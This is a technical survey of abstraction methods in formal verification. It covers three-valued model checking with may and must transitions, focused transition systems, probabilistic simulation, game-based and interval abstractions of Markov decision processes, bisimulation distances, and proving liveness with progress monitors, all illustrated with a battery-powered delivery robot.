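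To build a model from groups of concrete states, a tool uses the steps of the existential abstraction as may steps. It adds a must step from one group to another if every state in the first can step to some state in the second. *Abstraction-based Model Checking using Modal Transition Systems* (Godefroid, Huth and Jagadeesan, 2001) adapted existing abstraction methods to compute both kinds of step. According to Godefroid's *May/Must Abstraction-Based Software Model Checking For Sound Verification and Falsification*, this takes no more computation than the over-approximation alone.

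To evaluate a CTL* formula, the checker first moves all negations inward to the basic facts. The quantifier A ranges over all runs of may steps, and E requires a run of must steps. Any formula that is true in the model under this rule is true of every concrete system that refines the model. The proof for A is the same as for ACTL*. For E, suppose some run of must steps from t satisfies ψ. The fourth condition lets us build a concrete run from s, one step at a time, with related states at every position, so Eψ holds at s. The induction treats each quantifier separately, so a formula can contain both A and E. The same rule works for the mu-calculus.

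### True, false and unknown

A formula that fails this test may still be true of the concrete system. To refute it, the checker tests the negation under the same rule. If neither the formula nor its negation passes, the answer is "unknown". For a single step, the rules are:

| Formula | True if | False if |
|---|---|---|
| AX φ | φ is true after every may step | φ is false after some must step |
| EX φ | φ is true after some must step | φ is false after every may step |

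*Model Checking Partial State Spaces with 3-Valued Temporal Logics* (Bruns and Godefroid, 1999) develops a three-valued logic of this kind for searches that stop before visiting every state. Its models have unknown facts but no unknown steps. A single extra state represents everything the search has not visited. Every fact is unknown in that state, and its only step leads back to itself. Suppose a search of the robot stops at charge 50. Then "the next state is high" is true and "the robot can dock in its next step" is false, whatever the rest of the system looks like, but "eventually docked" is unknown.

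Bruns and Godefroid proved that a formula that is true or false in a partial model has the same value in every more complete model. They also proved a converse in the style of the Hennessy-Milner theorem. If every formula that is true or false in one model has the same value in another, the second model refines the first.

*Generalized Model Checking* (Bruns and Godefroid, 2000) showed that an ordinary model checker can compute the three-valued answer in two runs. The first run counts every unknown against the formula, and the second counts it in the formula's favour. The formula is true if it passes the first run, false if it fails the second, and unknown otherwise. When steps can be unknown too, the first run uses may steps for A and must steps for E, and the second swaps them.

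Three-valued models change the refinement loop that Clarke and colleagues introduced in 2000. The engineer can check any formula, not only a universal one. If the answer is "false", the formula is certainly false of the concrete system, so the tool does not have to replay a counterexample. The tool refines the model only when the answer is "unknown". Godefroid names Yasm, a model checker from 2006, as a tool that uses three-valued models.

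### The robot again

In the robot's abstract model, the step from low to docked is a must step because the robot can dock from every charge between 1 and 20. The step from docked to high is also a must step because the dock is a single concrete state. The steps from high to itself and from high to low are only may steps, because the robot cannot go from charge 21 to another high charge and can go to a low charge only from charge 21.

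The engineer can now prove AG(low → EX docked), which means that whenever the charge is low, the robot can dock in its next step. This formula mixes A and E, so an over-approximation alone could not prove it. EX docked is false at the start, because no may step leads from high to docked. EX low held in the over-approximation but not for the real robot, and its value is now unknown.

Since high has no must step, no formula of the form EX φ can be true there. As a result, a finer model can give fewer definite answers than a coarser one. Suppose a model has only two states, "powered" (docked, or away with charge 1 to 100) and "empty". Every real state in powered can step to a real state in powered, so powered has a must step to itself. This makes the formula EG ¬empty, "on some run the battery never runs empty", true in powered. After the engineer splits powered into docked, high and low, this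 formula is unknown.

### Mixed models

One way to avoid this loss is to keep larger groups in the model alongside the smaller ones. In *Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems* (1997), Dams, Gerth and Grumberg developed a theory that allows groups to overlap and treats the two kinds of step separately. They proved that every mu-calculus formula that is true in the abstract model is also true in the concrete system. The same therefore holds for every CTL* formula.

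For the robot, let "charged" be an additional group containing all away states with charge 1 to 100. Every high state can step to a charged state, so high has a must step to charged. The may steps from high to high and from high to low already cover every step the robot can take from a high state, so the model does not need a may step to charged. Adding one would make the model less precise. High and low are both unknown in "charged", so AX(high ∨ low) would change from true to unknown.

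Models in which a must step need not be a may step are called mixed transition systems. Some of them describe no possible system. For example, a state might have a must step to a docked state while all its may steps lead to undocked states. No system refines such a model, so a formula proved on it applies to no real system. This cannot happen in a modal transition system, where every must step is also a may step.

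Must steps can also show that a system does not get stuck. Dams and colleagues point out that universal liveness has an existential side, because "every run reaches p" requires the system to have a next step until p holds. In the traffic-light example, the abstract light always eventually leaves red, but simulation alone does not rule out the real light freezing on red. A must step from red to "go" rules this out. With the must step from high to charged, every abstract state that the robot can reach by may steps has a must step. The formula AG EX true therefore holds, so the robot never deadlocks.

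### Must steps into sets of states

A must step to "charged" still loses information. Every high state can step to a state that is high or low, but EX(high ∨ low) is unknown because high and low are each unknown in "charged". A must step into the set {high, low} keeps this information, because it means that every concrete state in high can step to a state in at least one of the two groups. EX φ is true if some must step leads into a set in which every member satisfies φ, so EX(high ∨ low) is now true.

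Kim Larsen and Liu Xinxin introduced such steps in 1990. Shoham and Grumberg's *Monotonic Abstraction-Refinement for CTL* (2004) used them for abstraction and called them "hyper-transitions". With these steps, splitting groups never loses a definite answer. For the robot, EG ¬empty is true again, because from high it can go to high or low, from low to docked, and from docked back to high, and none of these states is empty.

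These models, which combine must steps into sets of states with ordinary may steps, still do not give every answer that their groups of states could support. Shoham and Grumberg (2006) showed this in *3-Valued Abstraction* and proposed another class of models that achieves the greatest possible precision.

The following table compares the answers for the robot at its start, using the groups docked, high, low and empty:

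| Formula | Must steps to single states | Must steps into sets | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG ¬empty | true | true | true |
| AG(low → EX docked) | true | true | true |
| EX docked | false | false | false |
| EG ¬empty | unknown | true | true |
| EX low | unknown | unknown | false |
| EF docked | unknown | unknown | true |

EF docked, "docking is reachable", stays unknown because the model has a loop at high, which the robot might take at every step. The checker starts with the docked state and repeatedly adds states that have a must step into the set built so far. It adds low, which has a must step to docked. It could add high only if both high and low were already in the set, so it never does.

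The correct answer here is "unknown", because both the working robot and the faulty one that jams at charge 57 refine this model, but only the working one can reach its dock.

Nejati and colleagues avoid such loops by letting one must step represent several concrete steps. Their model has a must step from one group to another if every state in the first can reach the second in finitely many steps without passing through other groups. Every high charge of the working robot can reach low this way, so the model has a must step from high to low and EF docked becomes true. In their example, a program starts with a positive integer x and subtracts 1 forever. With ordinary must steps, EF(x ≤ 0) stays unknown however often the engineer refines the model, but with the new steps it is true in a model with two states. However, formulas with X no longer carry over. The engineer also has to know that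 every state in the first group can reach the second, which may require a ranking function.

### Thorough semantics

Sometimes the three-valued answer is "unknown" even though the model contains enough information to decide. If p is unknown in a state, then "p or not p" is also unknown there, because the rules use only the values of the two parts, not the fact that both depend on p. Bruns and Godefroid therefore defined a second, "thorough" semantics in *Generalized Model Checking*. Under it, a formula is true if it holds in every complete system that refines the model, false if it fails in all of them, and unknown otherwise.

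Godefroid gives an example with a short program. It sets x to 1 and y to 0, then sets x to twice an unknown integer and y to another unknown integer, and finally sets x to 1 and y to 0 again. The model records only whether each variable is odd. Consider the property

X(y is odd) ∧ G(x is odd ∨ y is even).

After the second assignment, x is even but y may be odd or even, so both halves of the property are unknown. The ordinary three-valued answer is therefore "unknown". But the first half requires y to be odd after the second assignment, and the second half requires it to be even. Since y cannot be both, the thorough answer is "false".

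For the robot, the thorough answer to EF docked is still "unknown", because the working robot and the jammed robot both refine the model.

The thorough semantics takes more computation because the checker has to consider all possible completions of the model. If every fact is unknown, asking whether some completion satisfies a formula amounts to asking whether the formula is satisfiable at all. Godefroid compares the costs as the formula grows:

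| Logic | Ordinary three-valued check | Deciding whether some completion satisfies the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Propositional logic | linear | NP-complete |
| CTL | linear | EXPTIME-complete |
| Mu-calculus | in NP and co-NP | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

EXPTIME-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems take doubly exponential time. A thorough answer requires solving at most two such problems, one for the formula and one for its negation. Bruns and Godefroid first placed the LTL problem in EXPTIME, which Godefroid and Nir Piterman later corrected to 2EXPTIME. Running time grows more slowly with the size of the model, and for CTL it is quadratic in the number of states.

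Many common formulas do not need the thorough check. Suppose that only facts are unknown, not steps, and that no fact appears in the formula both with and without a negation. The checker can then give each unknown fact its least favourable value without needing any fact to be both true and false. These values give a real completion, so a formula that fails the pessimistic run is false of some system that refines the model. The same reasoning applies to the optimistic run, so the two semantics agree.

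### True properties that no finite model can prove

Splitting groups eventually determines whether each formula is true of a finite system, but an infinite system may have no finite model that is precise enough. In *The Existence of Finite Abstractions for Branching Time Model Checking* (2004), Dams and Namjoshi called a type of model complete if every concrete system that has a property refines some finite model of that type in which that property is true. They proved that modal and mixed transition systems whose must steps lead to single states are not complete for existential properties.

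Their proof for liveness uses a program with one integer variable x, which can start at any value and goes up or down by 1 at each step. The property EF(x = 0), "zero is reachable", is true from every starting value. Suppose the program refines a finite model with N states in which this property is also true.

1. From every abstract initial state, some run of must steps reaches an abstract state where x = 0 is true. If the run visits a state twice on the way, we can cut out the part in between, so fewer than N steps are enough.
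2. Every starting value of x corresponds to some abstract initial state. By the fourth condition of refinement, the program can match the must steps from that state one by one.
3. The program can therefore reach zero in fewer than N steps from every starting value. But from x = N, it needs at least N steps, which is a contradiction.

Fairness conditions do not help. If a fair run reaches zero, cutting out its loops leaves the rest of the run unchanged. The shorter run is still fair because fairness depends only on what happens infinitely often, so the bound of N steps still applies. For universal properties, however, finite models with fairness conditions are complete.

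Existential safety properties can fail in the same way. Dams and Namjoshi describe a system with infinitely many initial states, numbered from 0. From initial state i, the system passes through i + 1 states labelled p and then stays forever in a state labelled q. The property is that on some run, p holds for as long as q does not. In any finite model, some abstract initial state must represent infinitely many of the concrete ones. Suppose a run of must transitions from that abstract state satisfies the property. If the run stays in p forever, the concrete system would also have a run that does so, but it has none. If the run reaches q after some number k of steps, infinitely many concrete initial states would reach q within k steps, but only finitely many do.

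Nejati and colleagues let one abstract step represent several concrete steps. This would solve the integer example but not the general problem. Dams and Namjoshi changed the safety example so that the labels alternate before q appears, and the number of alternations grows without limit from one initial state to the next. Repeating labels does not change the number of alternations, so the same argument still applies.

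Must steps into sets solve the original safety example. Every state labelled p can step to a state labelled p or q, so a must step into the set {p, q} is enough to prove the property with two abstract states. For the integer program, a must step from "nonzero" into {zero, nonzero} leaves EF(x = 0) unknown, because a path in the model may keep returning to "nonzero" forever. Proving liveness therefore requires fairness conditions as well as must steps into sets.

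### Focused transition systems

Dams and Namjoshi combined these ideas in the focused transition system. It has may steps, must steps and a fairness condition, and adds two operations that change the description of a state without taking a step in the program. A focus operation splits an abstract state into several cases that together cover it. A de-focus operation replaces a state with a set of more general descriptions that all apply to it, so the checker can prove each part of a conjunction separately.

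For the integer program, the main abstract state is "can reach zero". It focuses into two cases, "is zero" and "can reach zero later". The second case has a must step back to "can reach zero", and the fairness condition excludes runs that go around this loop forever. A fourth state, in which every fact is unknown, is the target of may steps that do not matter for the property.

EF(x = 0) is true in this model. In the first case x is already zero, and in the second the must step leads back to the main state, but the fairness condition rules out returning there forever. To show that the program refines the model, the engineer matches each must step by moving x one closer to zero. A run that starts at x = 57 reaches "is zero" after 57 steps, so it meets the fairness condition. The proof of refinement uses the distance to zero as a ranking function, but the finite model does not need to record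 it.

Dams and Namjoshi proved that focused transition systems are sound and complete for all properties that a certain kind of tree automaton can express, including all of CTL* and the mu-calculus. They build a finite model from the property alone, and every system with the property refines this model. Grumberg and Long's tableau serves the same purpose, but only for universal properties. The model's size is linear in the length of the formula for CTL and the mu-calculus, and exponential for CTL*. Earlier constructions with ordinary transition systems could be exponentially large even for ACTL.

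Completeness means that a suitable finite model exists, but it does not give an automatic method for verifying infinite systems. A program refines the model built from a property exactly when the program has that property, so proving refinement is as hard as proving the property directly. A small system with the property is useful only if it also abstracts the real system. For example, a single state labelled p satisfies EF p, but it does not abstract a system that reaches p only after several steps.

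Dams and Namjoshi's *Automata as Abstractions* (2005) simplified the theory by using tree automata themselves as abstract models. An automaton represents all the systems it accepts, and a property is true of the automaton if all those systems have the property. Soundness and completeness then follow almost immediately from the definitions. Testing whether the accepted systems are included among those with the property is EXPTIME-hard, so the paper also gave a simulation test that is sufficient for inclusion and takes polynomial time for common kinds of fairness condition. However, an automaton of this kind may be exponentially larger than an equivalent focused transition system.

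Kedar Namjoshi had proposed a different solution in 2003. Dams and Namjoshi describe it as abstracting the model-checking game instead of the program. A prover tries to show that the program has the property, and an opponent tries to refute it. The prover chooses at "or" and E, and the opponent chooses at "and" and A. The abstraction may give the opponent more moves and the prover fewer, so if the prover can still win, the property is true of the program. In the integer example, the prover needs the sign of x to choose between subtracting and adding 1, and needs the distance to zero as a ranking function. With such additions, this method is complete too, but each abstract game is valid for only one property.

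## Probabilistic systems, from 1989

May and must transitions record whether a step is possible or certain, but not how likely it is. Engineers can't promise that messages will never get lost or that motors will never fail, so a realistic requirement might be that the robot runs empty with probability at most 0.001. An abstract model then has to preserve probabilities, or at least bounds on them.

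### Matching probabilities

The simplest probabilistic model is a Markov chain, in which each state has a fixed probability of stepping to each other state. Kim Larsen and Arne Skou extended bisimulation to probabilistic systems in 1989 and published the journal version in 1991. For a Markov chain, an equivalence relation R is a probabilistic bisimulation if related states have the same labels and the same total probability of stepping into each class of R.

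Suppose one robot docks at bay 1 with probability 0.5, docks at bay 2 with probability 0.4 and jams with probability 0.1. Another robot docks at its only bay with probability 0.9 and jams with probability 0.1. If nothing distinguishes the bays afterwards, the robots are bisimilar, because only the total probability of docking matters, and it is 0.9 for both. Probability theorists already knew this condition on total probabilities as lumpability.

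Simulation needs a different definition, because it relates states in one direction only and so has no classes to compare. Bengt Jonsson and Larsen solved this in 1991 with weight functions. Let μ and μ′ be the distributions over the next states of s and t. A weight function Δ divides the probability in μ among the states of μ′, so that Δ(s′, t′) is the amount that goes from s′ to t′. It must meet three conditions:

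- Δ(s′, t′) is positive only if (s′, t′) is in R.
- For each s′, the amounts leaving s′ add up to μ(s′).
- For each t′, the amounts arriving at t′ add up to μ′(t′).

R is a simulation if, for every pair (s, t) in R, the two states have the same labels and such a weight function exists.

*Flow Faster*, by Zhang, Hermanns and colleagues, also allows the transition probabilities from a state to add up to less than 1. The missing probability counts as an outcome that any state can match. For example, a robot moves from the state "trying" to "docked" with probability 0.9 and to "jammed" with probability 0.1. A partial model gives docking a probability of 0.8 and leaves the other 0.2 unspecified. The weight function assigns the 0.8 to docked and splits the missing 0.2 equally between docked and jammed. The totals are then 0.9 and 0.1, as in the full model, so the full model simulates the partial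 one. The reverse fails because the partial model has only 0.8 to match a docking probability of 0.9.

If the outgoing probabilities of every state sum to 1, simulation between Markov chains is symmetric. Reversing the weight function gives a weight function for the opposite direction, so the two states are bisimilar. Simulation therefore allows no coarser models of such chains than bisimulation does, though it can when the model also contains nondeterministic choices.

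In a Markov decision process (MDP), an agent chooses an action at each state, and chance then determines the next state. State t simulates state s if every distribution available at s has a matching distribution at t. Segala and Lynch (1995), in *Probabilistic Simulations for Probabilistic Processes*, relaxed this condition by allowing the match to be a random mixture of t's distributions. For example, if t has one distribution that always goes left and another that always goes right, choosing between them with equal probability matches a step from s that goes each way with probability 0.5. The two definitions agree when each action has a single distribution, but merging states can give one action several distributions.

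Finding a weight function is a maximum-flow problem, in which probability flows from the states of μ to the related states of μ′. An algorithm has to solve this problem again each time it deletes a pair from R. Zhang and colleagues reuse the previous flow, which reduces the total time for Markov chains from |S|⁷ / log |S| to M² · |S|, where |S| is the number of states and M is the number of transitions.

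### Which formulas carry over

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) replaces the quantifiers A and E of CTL with bounds on the probability that a run satisfies a temporal formula. *PCTL Model Checking of Markov Chains* gives the example of a telecommunications standard that requires a network to elect a leader with probability at least 0.999, or P≥0.999(F elected) in PCTL.

In an MDP, the bound must hold under every policy, meaning every rule by which the agent might choose its actions.

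Bisimilar states satisfy the same PCTL formulas. *Comparative branching-time semantics for Markov chains* (Baier, Katoen and colleagues, 2005) describes the converse for Markov chains, that states satisfying the same PCTL formulas are bisimilar. PCTL therefore corresponds to probabilistic bisimulation as CTL does to ordinary bisimulation.

Simulation preserves only the "safe" formulas of PCTL, the counterpart of ACTL*. In the example with missing probability, P≤0.1(F jammed) carries over from the full model to the partial one, but P≥0.9(F docked) does not, because the partial model guarantees a probability of only 0.8. Lower bounds carry over from the partial model to the full one, as P≥0.8(F docked) does here.

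When no probability is missing, each policy of the concrete MDP has a matching abstract policy, possibly a randomized one, with the same probability of docking. A lower bound on docking that holds under every abstract policy therefore also carries over to the concrete MDP. Alpern and Schneider's division of properties extends to fully probabilistic systems as well. Katoen, Song and Zhang proved in *Probably Safe or Live* that every property of such a system is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

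### Merging states that fail at different rates

Suppose the robot crosses either a dry corridor, where it fails with probability 0.1, or a wet one, where it fails with probability 0.3. Merging the two gives an abstract state "corridor" with a choice between two distributions, so the model gives only a range for the failure probability, from 0.1 to 0.3.

The robot fails with probability at most 0.3 in the model and in both corridors, but an upper bound of 0.1 would be wrong for the wet corridor. Only the bound on the safe side transfers, which is the upper bound for a failure and the lower bound for a desired event.

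The interval can widen over time, because the abstract model allows a new choice at each visit. A robot that always uses the dry corridor fails at least once in ten crossings with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. In the abstract model, this probability can be as high as 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97.

Taking the average, 0.2, would avoid the interval but lose the guarantee. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) gives an MDP in which the agent can reach its goal with probability at most 0.6. After one merge with averaging, this maximum becomes 0.5, and after a different merge it becomes 1.

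### Separating the agent's choice from the abstraction's

Now let the robot choose its speed:

| | Slow | Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Dry corridor | fails with probability 0.1 | fails with probability 0.5 |
| Wet corridor | fails with probability 0.3 | fails with probability 0.6 |

The robot can keep its failure probability at or below 0.3 in either corridor by going slowly. Ordinary abstraction cannot prove this because it puts all four distributions into one state and treats them as choices of the same kind. The lowest failure probability in the merged state is 0.1, but the robot would have to choose a dry floor as well as a slow speed to get it. The highest is 0.6, so the model shows only that every policy has a failure probability between 0.1 and 0.6.

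Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2006), in *Game-based Abstraction for Markov Decision Processes*, separate the two kinds of choice by turning the abstract model into a game. Each abstract state is a group of concrete states, and player 1 chooses one of them. Player 2, the agent, then chooses one of the distributions available in that concrete state, and chance determines the next group. The game does not need to store the concrete states, because a single option for player 1 can represent all the states in a group that offer the same distributions over groups.

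Solving the game under different aims for the two players gives four bounds:

| Value in the concrete MDP | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest failure probability the agent can achieve | both players minimize: 0.1 | player 1 maximizes, the agent minimizes: 0.3 |
| Highest failure probability the agent can cause | player 1 minimizes, the agent maximizes: 0.5 | both players maximize: 0.6 |

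The upper bound of 0.3 in the first row proves that a safe policy exists, which the over-approximation alone could not establish. The separation works much like may and must transitions, since it records what the agent can achieve in every concrete state of the group.

In an example from Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching a target are 0.789 and 0.947. Game-based abstraction places the lowest between 0.7 and 0.889 and the highest between 0.889 and 1. Ordinary abstraction gives the interval from 0.7 to 1 for both. In the worst case, where the lowest probability is near 0 and the highest near 1, ordinary abstraction gives the interval from 0 to 1, which contains no information.

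The method was tested on Zeroconf, a protocol by which a new device chooses its own network address at random. The device sends four probes, two seconds apart, to check whether another device has the address, and starts using it if no reply arrives. Since messages can get lost, the device may take an address already in use. The abstraction records only whether the address is fresh or taken and how many devices have yet to receive a message. With eight existing devices and 64 addresses, the abstraction reduced the model from 838,905 states to 881. The size of the abstract model grows linearly with the number of devices and does not depend on the number of addresses.

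In that model the device eventually gets a fresh address with probability at least 0.999987, and the game gives bounds of 0.999938 and 0.9999998 on this minimum. The interval is narrow in absolute terms, but its upper bound on the probability of failure is 0.000062, nearly five times the true maximum of about 0.000013. The prototype also built the full MDP before abstracting it, so abstraction saved work only in the later analysis.

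The gap between the bounds shows how much precision the abstraction has lost. When the gap is too large, the engineer can split groups and solve the game again. Kattenbelt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2010) developed this into a full method in *A Game-based Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*.

Games do not remove spurious loops. For the original delivery robot, with its high charges merged, player 1 can pick charge 100 at every visit, so the robot never leaves "high". The game then gives only the trivial bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability of docking, although the real robot always docks. Randomness can break such a loop. If every high state had at least a 0.01 chance of stepping to "low", the probability of still being in "high" after k steps would be at most 0.99ᵏ, whatever player 1 chose, so the robot would leave "high" with probability 1.

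### Interval MDPs

An interval MDP keeps the agent's actions and gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead of an exact probability. In the merged corridor, "slow" fails with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and "fast" fails with a probability between 0.5 and 0.6. A solver computes a guarantee by having an opponent pick the worst distribution within the intervals after the agent acts.

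The best guarantee depends on whether the agent moves before or after the concrete state is chosen. Suppose that in one corridor the left side fails with probability 0.1 and the right side with 0.5, while in the other corridor these numbers are swapped. In the game, the agent learns which concrete state player 1 has chosen and picks the safer side, so it can keep the failure probability at 0.1. In the interval MDP, the agent has to choose first. Both sides then have the interval from 0.1 to 0.5, so the best guarantee is 0.5. The interval model's policy needs only the group, which is an advantage if that is all the controller can see.

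Schmidt and colleagues compared averaging, interval MDPs and games on standard benchmarks. They proved that, however the states are grouped, the true value lies between the worst and best values of the interval MDP, and also between those of the game. A poor grouping therefore makes the bounds less precise but never wrong. The game usually gave the narrower interval, often with width 0. Averaging often produced good policies too, but sometimes produced very bad ones, with nothing to indicate which policies were bad.

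The paper's main contribution is a way to group states to suit one property. The method first solves the full Markov decision process (MDP), then looks for minimal sets of facts, such as "the battery is at least 1", that guarantee that a state's probability of satisfying the property lies in a chosen range. It groups states that meet the same sets of facts. In one example, an electric taxi on a grid must not run out of battery, and whether it has a passenger makes no difference.

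The simplest version kept fewer than 20% of the states on 13 of 14 benchmarks. A finer version, which repeats the search for several ranges of probability, gave narrow bounds on 10 of the 14 and good policies on 5. Having to solve the full model first defeats the usual purpose of abstraction, so Schmidt and colleagues also used facts found on small models to group the states of larger ones. The larger models shrank to less than 20% of their size. Some of the resulting policies were close to optimal, and others were as bad as possible.

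### Intervals from data

Intervals can also represent uncertainty about the system itself. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues, 2026) builds interval MDPs for systems with continuous states and unknown dynamics, using only recorded transitions. The method divides the state space into a grid of cells. Each interval must cover both the statistical error and the differences between states in the same cell.

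The method assumes a known limit on how fast each coordinate of the next state can change as the current state changes. Around each recorded next state, it draws a box large enough to contain the next states of the whole cell under the same random disturbance. The fraction of boxes that lie entirely inside a target region gives a lower estimate of the probability of reaching that region, and the fraction that touch it gives an upper estimate. Standard confidence bounds for proportions then widen the interval between the two estimates.

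A simulated robot with two position and two velocity coordinates, each divided into 30 ranges, has 810,000 cells. For each cell and action, an ordinary interval MDP has up to 810,000 probability intervals, one for each target cell. Nazeri and colleagues assume that independent disturbances act on the four coordinates, so they can bound each coordinate separately, using about 120 intervals in total. This factored model also gives tighter bounds, because the permitted chance of error is spread over fewer intervals and a box only has to fit inside a range along one axis at a time.

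They compared it with the best earlier method, which does not use factoring. The table shows the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal, at 95% confidence. The unicycle must also avoid an obstacle.

| System | Samples per cell and action | Ordinary interval MDP | Factored interval MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 1,000 | 0.09% | 26.80% |
| Unicycle | 25,000 | 86.06% | 92.19% |
| Four-coordinate robot | 25,000 | out of memory | 86.84% |

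The factored model of the four-coordinate robot took 3.4 gigabytes instead of about 80. The 95% confidence covers all abstract policies at once, so an engineer can search for the best policy with the same data and keep the guarantee. These results assume independence and a limit on change, neither of which the method checks.

### Distances between states

Exact probabilistic bisimulation fails when probabilities differ even slightly. A robot that jams with probability 0.1 is not bisimilar to one that jams with probability 0.1001, although no customer would notice the difference. Josée Desharnais and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no relation with a distance in 1999. In 2001, Franck van Breugel and James Worrell showed how to compute such distances in polynomial time for finite systems.

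For a Markov chain, one can define the distance d(s, t) as 1 if the labels of s and t differ, and otherwise as

d(s, t) = γ · min Σ Δ(s′, t′) · d(s′, t′).

The sum runs over all pairs of next states, and the minimum over all ways Δ of dividing the probability of one distribution among the states of the other. Each Δ is a weight function without the first condition, so it can assign probability to pairs of unrelated states, but the sum multiplies that probability by the distance between them. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later differences count less. The distance is the least solution of these equations, and for positive γ it is 0 exactly when the states are bisimilar.

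*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2004) adapts these distances to MDPs with rewards. It adds the difference in immediate reward and takes the maximum over actions. With later rewards discounted by γ, the best total rewards from two states then differ by at most the distance between the states, so merging states that are close together causes only a limited error.

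The limit on the error depends on how far ahead the agent looks, which is set by the discount factor γ. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, bounds the error by the sum of two terms divided by 1 − γ, which multiplies the sum by 10 for γ = 0.9 and by 1,000 for γ = 0.999. The first term measures how far the abstract problem is from being solved, and the second is the largest distance between a state and the states that represent it after abstraction. Rosas recommends refining the abstraction once the first term has fallen to the size of the second. Related distances also appear in the theory of continuous systems, in abstract models that neural networks learn and in a result about shutting down AI systems.

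### Small errors over unlimited time

Without discounting (γ = 1), the distance can jump. Suppose the robot is in a safe area, where it stays with probability 1 at each step in the model but only 0.999 in reality, and it never returns once it leaves.

| The robot leaves the safe area | Model | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| within 100 steps | 0 | 0.095 |
| within 1,000 steps | 0 | 0.632 |
| ever | 0 | 1 |

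The distance d between the two safe states satisfies d = γ(0.999 d + 0.001). The solution is about 0.009 for γ = 0.9 and about 0.09 for γ = 0.99. For γ = 1 it is exactly 1, and it would still be 1 if the chance of leaving were one in a billion.

For properties with a time limit, the possible error grows gradually with the number of steps. If the model's distribution and the real system's disagree on at most a fraction ε of the probability at each step, the two systems can be run side by side so that they separate with probability at most ε per step. The probability of any event decided within k steps then differs by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, which is at most kε. With ε = 0.001 and k = 100, the first bound is the 0.095 in the table. Without a time limit, no such bound exists in general.

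Some properties with no time limit are still stable. In a finite Markov chain, the probability of an LTL property varies continuously with the transition probabilities, as long as no transition becomes possible or impossible. The dangerous errors are therefore transitions that wrongly have probability 0 in the model.

Data can never show that a step has probability 0, since a step that nobody has observed may still be possible. Every upper bound in the models of Nazeri and colleagues is therefore positive, and they point out that this makes some properties trivial. For example, if every step might lead to an unsafe cell, the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is 0, however much data the engineer collects. A guarantee for the next 100 steps can still be useful.

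The undiscounted distance is even more sensitive than LTL. Two machines that toss a fair coin forever have distance 0. If one coin lands heads with probability 0.501, the distance is 1, although both machines can still take the same steps. The distance reflects the long-run share of heads, which LTL cannot express.

*Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) defines a stricter relation that excludes such cases and gives an efficient algorithm for computing it. If two states are robustly bisimilar, small errors in the transition probabilities cause only a small distance between them. *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (Fatmi and Kiefer, 2026) proves the converse and extends the analysis to states that are not bisimilar. An engineer who has estimated a model from measurements can therefore find out which of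 its distances are reliable, with little more computation than it takes to calculate the distances.

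## Liveness under finite abstraction, from 1999

Games and intervals bound the robot's chance of failure, but neither removes the spurious loop at its merged "high" state. Because of such loops, people often say that abstraction does not preserve liveness. This confuses whether a property carries over with whether it holds in the model. "On every run, eventually p" is universal, so it does carry over from an over-approximation, as long as the concrete system cannot get stuck. The difficulty is that spurious loops often make it false in the model, and the engineer then learns nothing about the system. (Existential liveness, such as "some run reaches p", needs must steps instead.)

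### Why no finite model can count down

Pnueli (2008), in *Using Abstraction to Verify Arbitrary Temporal Properties*, illustrates the difficulty with the countdown program, which he calls LOOP. LOOP subtracts 1 from a natural number y until y is 0, so it always terminates, but its abstract model, which has only the states "positive" and "zero", can stay in "positive" forever.

Choosing better groups cannot help. Suppose some over-approximation of LOOP has N states.

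1. Start LOOP at y = N + 1. It passes through N + 1 states in which y is positive and the program has not finished.
2. The matching abstract run also passes through N + 1 unfinished states. Since the model has only N states, at least one of them occurs twice.
3. The model can repeat the part between these two visits forever, so "eventually finished" is false in it.

The program's two-state stutter quotient escapes this argument because it is not an over-approximation.

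The argument works because LOOP can run for arbitrarily many steps. If every run reaches p within k steps, the engineer can group states by the largest number of steps they may still need to reach p, from 0 to k. Every step before p then leads to a group with a smaller number, so the model has no loop before p. A finite over-approximation without fairness conditions can therefore prove AF p exactly when some fixed number bounds the wait. For the delivery robot the wait is 81 steps, so no over-approximation with fewer than 82 states can prove that it docks.

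In the program INCREASE, y starts at 0 and grows by 1 as long as it is not negative. Pnueli wants to show that y eventually becomes positive and stays positive, written FG(y > 0). This is a liveness property of a program with infinitely many states, but it can be proved on an abstract model that keeps only the sign of y. In that model, "zero" steps to "positive", and "positive" steps only to itself. The proof succeeds because a single addition makes y positive, so the model does not need to record how many additions have happened.

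Invariants don't have this problem. Pnueli states that whenever AG p is true of a system, some finite abstraction proves it. Two abstract states are enough, one for the reachable concrete states and one for the unreachable ones, if an abstract state counts as satisfying p only when all its concrete states do. No step leads from a reachable state to an unreachable one, and p holds in every reachable state. Finding a usable description of these two groups may still be hard.

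### Adding a progress monitor

Kesten and Pnueli (1999), in *Verifying Liveness by Augmented Abstraction*, proposed adding information about progress to the program before abstracting it. For LOOP, the method has four steps:

1. Add a monitor, which is a variable "dec" that records what the last step did to y. Its value is 1 if y fell, 0 if y stayed the same and −1 if y rose. The monitor only observes, so the program can still do everything it could do before.
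2. Impose a fairness condition: if dec is 1 infinitely often, it must also be −1 infinitely often. This excludes no run of the real program, because a natural number cannot fall infinitely often without also rising infinitely often.
3. Abstract y to "zero" or "positive", but keep the exact value of dec.
4. Check the abstract model, counting only fair runs. "Positive" still has its loop, but on a run that stays there, dec is 1 infinitely often and never −1. That run is unfair, so every fair run finishes.

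Every concrete run meets the fairness condition. The abstraction drops the size of y but keeps dec, which records whether y is falling, so the matching abstract run meets the condition too. The result therefore carries over to LOOP.

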